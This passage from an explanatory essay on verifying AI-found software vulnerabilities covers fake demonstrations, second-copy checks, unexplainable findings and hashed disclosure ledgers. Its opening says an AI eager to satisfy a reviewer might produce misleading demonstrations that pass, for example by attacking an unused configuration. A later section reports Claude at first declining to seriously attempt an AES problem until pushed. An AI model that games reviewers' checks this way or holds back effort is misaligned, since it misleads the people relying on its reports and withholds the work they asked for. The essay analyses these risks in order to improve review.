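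The benefit also depends on the test being hard to fake. If 5 per cent of the false reports could pass, the reviewer would accept 49 of them along with the 12 real ones, and only 20 per cent of the accepted reports would be real. An AI system that works hard to satisfy a reviewer might well produce misleading demonstrations that pass, for instance by attacking a configuration that nobody uses. The test therefore has to include checking the conditions under which each demonstration works.

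### Where AI differs from a person with a strange claim

In the earlier cases, people were nearly always judging claims made by another person, usually one at a time. Anthropic says its public ledger of its models' findings had 7,349 entries by early November 2026. Few maintainers can give each strange report the attention that Fogh's colleagues gave him in conversation.

A reporter's reputation used to reduce the work of checking, though not very reliably. People took badBIOS seriously for weeks partly because Ruiu was well respected. A model has no career that a bad report could damage, and the person who forwards the report may not understand it well enough to answer questions. Reviewers can check a model's track record, but nearly all of it concerns familiar flaws. By the arithmetic above, a model could be right about 99 per cent of the buffer overflows it reports and still be wrong about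 most of its supposed new classes.

In other ways a model is easier to deal with than a person. A reviewer can ask it to explain a step again, remove an assumption or try the attack on a standard installation. A model could also search for a second example the same day it reported the first. Twillman's 1999 post was ignored partly because it concerned only one program, and a second example didn't appear publicly for nine months.

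In *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026), the security company Netskope describes trying something like this on its own products. Its team had Mythos Preview choose what to examine and prove each bug against a real system. A second copy of the model then repeated the proof on clean machines, and the model explained how the pieces fitted together.

The clean machines are a useful precaution because they rule out effects that depend on something left over from the first attempt. But a second copy of the same model doesn't provide the independent check that a rival team or the affected vendor would, because both copies were trained on the same text and are likely to make the same mistakes.

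In Anthropic's work on AES, Claude at first wouldn't seriously attempt the problem because it believed nobody could improve on the existing attacks on such a well-studied cipher. The researcher had to keep pushing it to look for new ideas. A model that inherits people's opinions about what is impossible may reject a new class of vulnerability for the same reasons they would.

Copies of a model do sometimes disagree. During the work on HAWK, one copy dismissed the central idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work. Running several copies is an easy way to avoid losing an idea to one hasty judgement, but it can't replace an outside check.

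The history of demonstrations applies most directly to AI findings, because a working attack is the same evidence whether a person or an AI built it. The time it took for new classes to be accepted is the least useful guide, because the delays came partly from the effort of writing exploits and finding further examples, which AI has greatly reduced.

### Could a finding be impossible to explain?

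The historical classes of vulnerability all have short explanations. Even speculative execution can be explained in a paragraph about a porter and a safe. An optimist could argue that it will always be possible to express AI findings in human terms too. A vulnerability breaks a rule that people care about, so somebody must be able to say what the attacker gained, for example that one customer read another's messages. People also wrote the programs or asked for them, and language models learned their concepts from human writing. The attack on HAWK relied on a kind of symmetry that mathematicians already knew about. For the attack on AES, the model devised a new technique, which it called a "Möbius Bridge", and people were eventually able to follow it.

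Reviewers can probably confirm the effect of a finding even when they don't understand its cause. For example, a reviewer can watch a stranger's program print another customer's message without knowing how the message got there. This is enough to establish that a vulnerability exists and that someone should address it.

The argument is weaker for causes, which make a vulnerability class useful. Suppose a model finds 40 attacks that all work, but the only account of what they have in common runs to thousands of pages. People could patch the 40 programs, but they couldn't teach programmers what to avoid. They might have to rely on another model's detector, which they could test but not understand. The 180 million lines of proof are a mild precedent, because people trust them without reading them, although they can read the claim being proved, which is short.

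An explanation may also come too late to be useful. The attack on AES took two people nearly a month to check, and Anthropic's researchers had other results from Claude to verify. So far, people appear to have been able to explain every public AI finding. But this is weak evidence about future findings, because one that nobody could explain would probably not get through triage and become public.

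### Demonstrations as weapons

Requiring a demonstration means that somebody has to build a working attack, which a thief or a careless recipient could use. The builder can limit the danger by showing only that the rule fails. Lopatic's 1995 program created a harmless file on his own group's server, and the researchers who attacked Google's cloud in 2025 stole a key from their own virtual machine. Anthropic could publish its HAWK code without endangering anyone because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything.

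When software is in use, finders usually send the demonstration privately to the maintainer and publish the details later. The public then has to take their word for what they found and when. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding in its ledger. A hash is a short code computed from the text of the report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but once the report is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

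Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and the date. Anthropic then adds the status and severity, and names the project and the kind of bug only when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic says withdrawn findings stay in the ledger, with the date and the reason. Keeping them there makes it harder for the company to drop its mistakes quietly, and helps outsiders measure the record of a finder that has no reputation of its own.

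But the secrecy makes a new class harder to recognise. People often notice a shared cause by comparing flaws in unrelated programs, as readers of Bugtraq did in the summer of 2000. While the ledger hides the project and the kind of bug, two maintainers with the same strange problem have no way to find each other, and only the company that holds all the reports can compare them.
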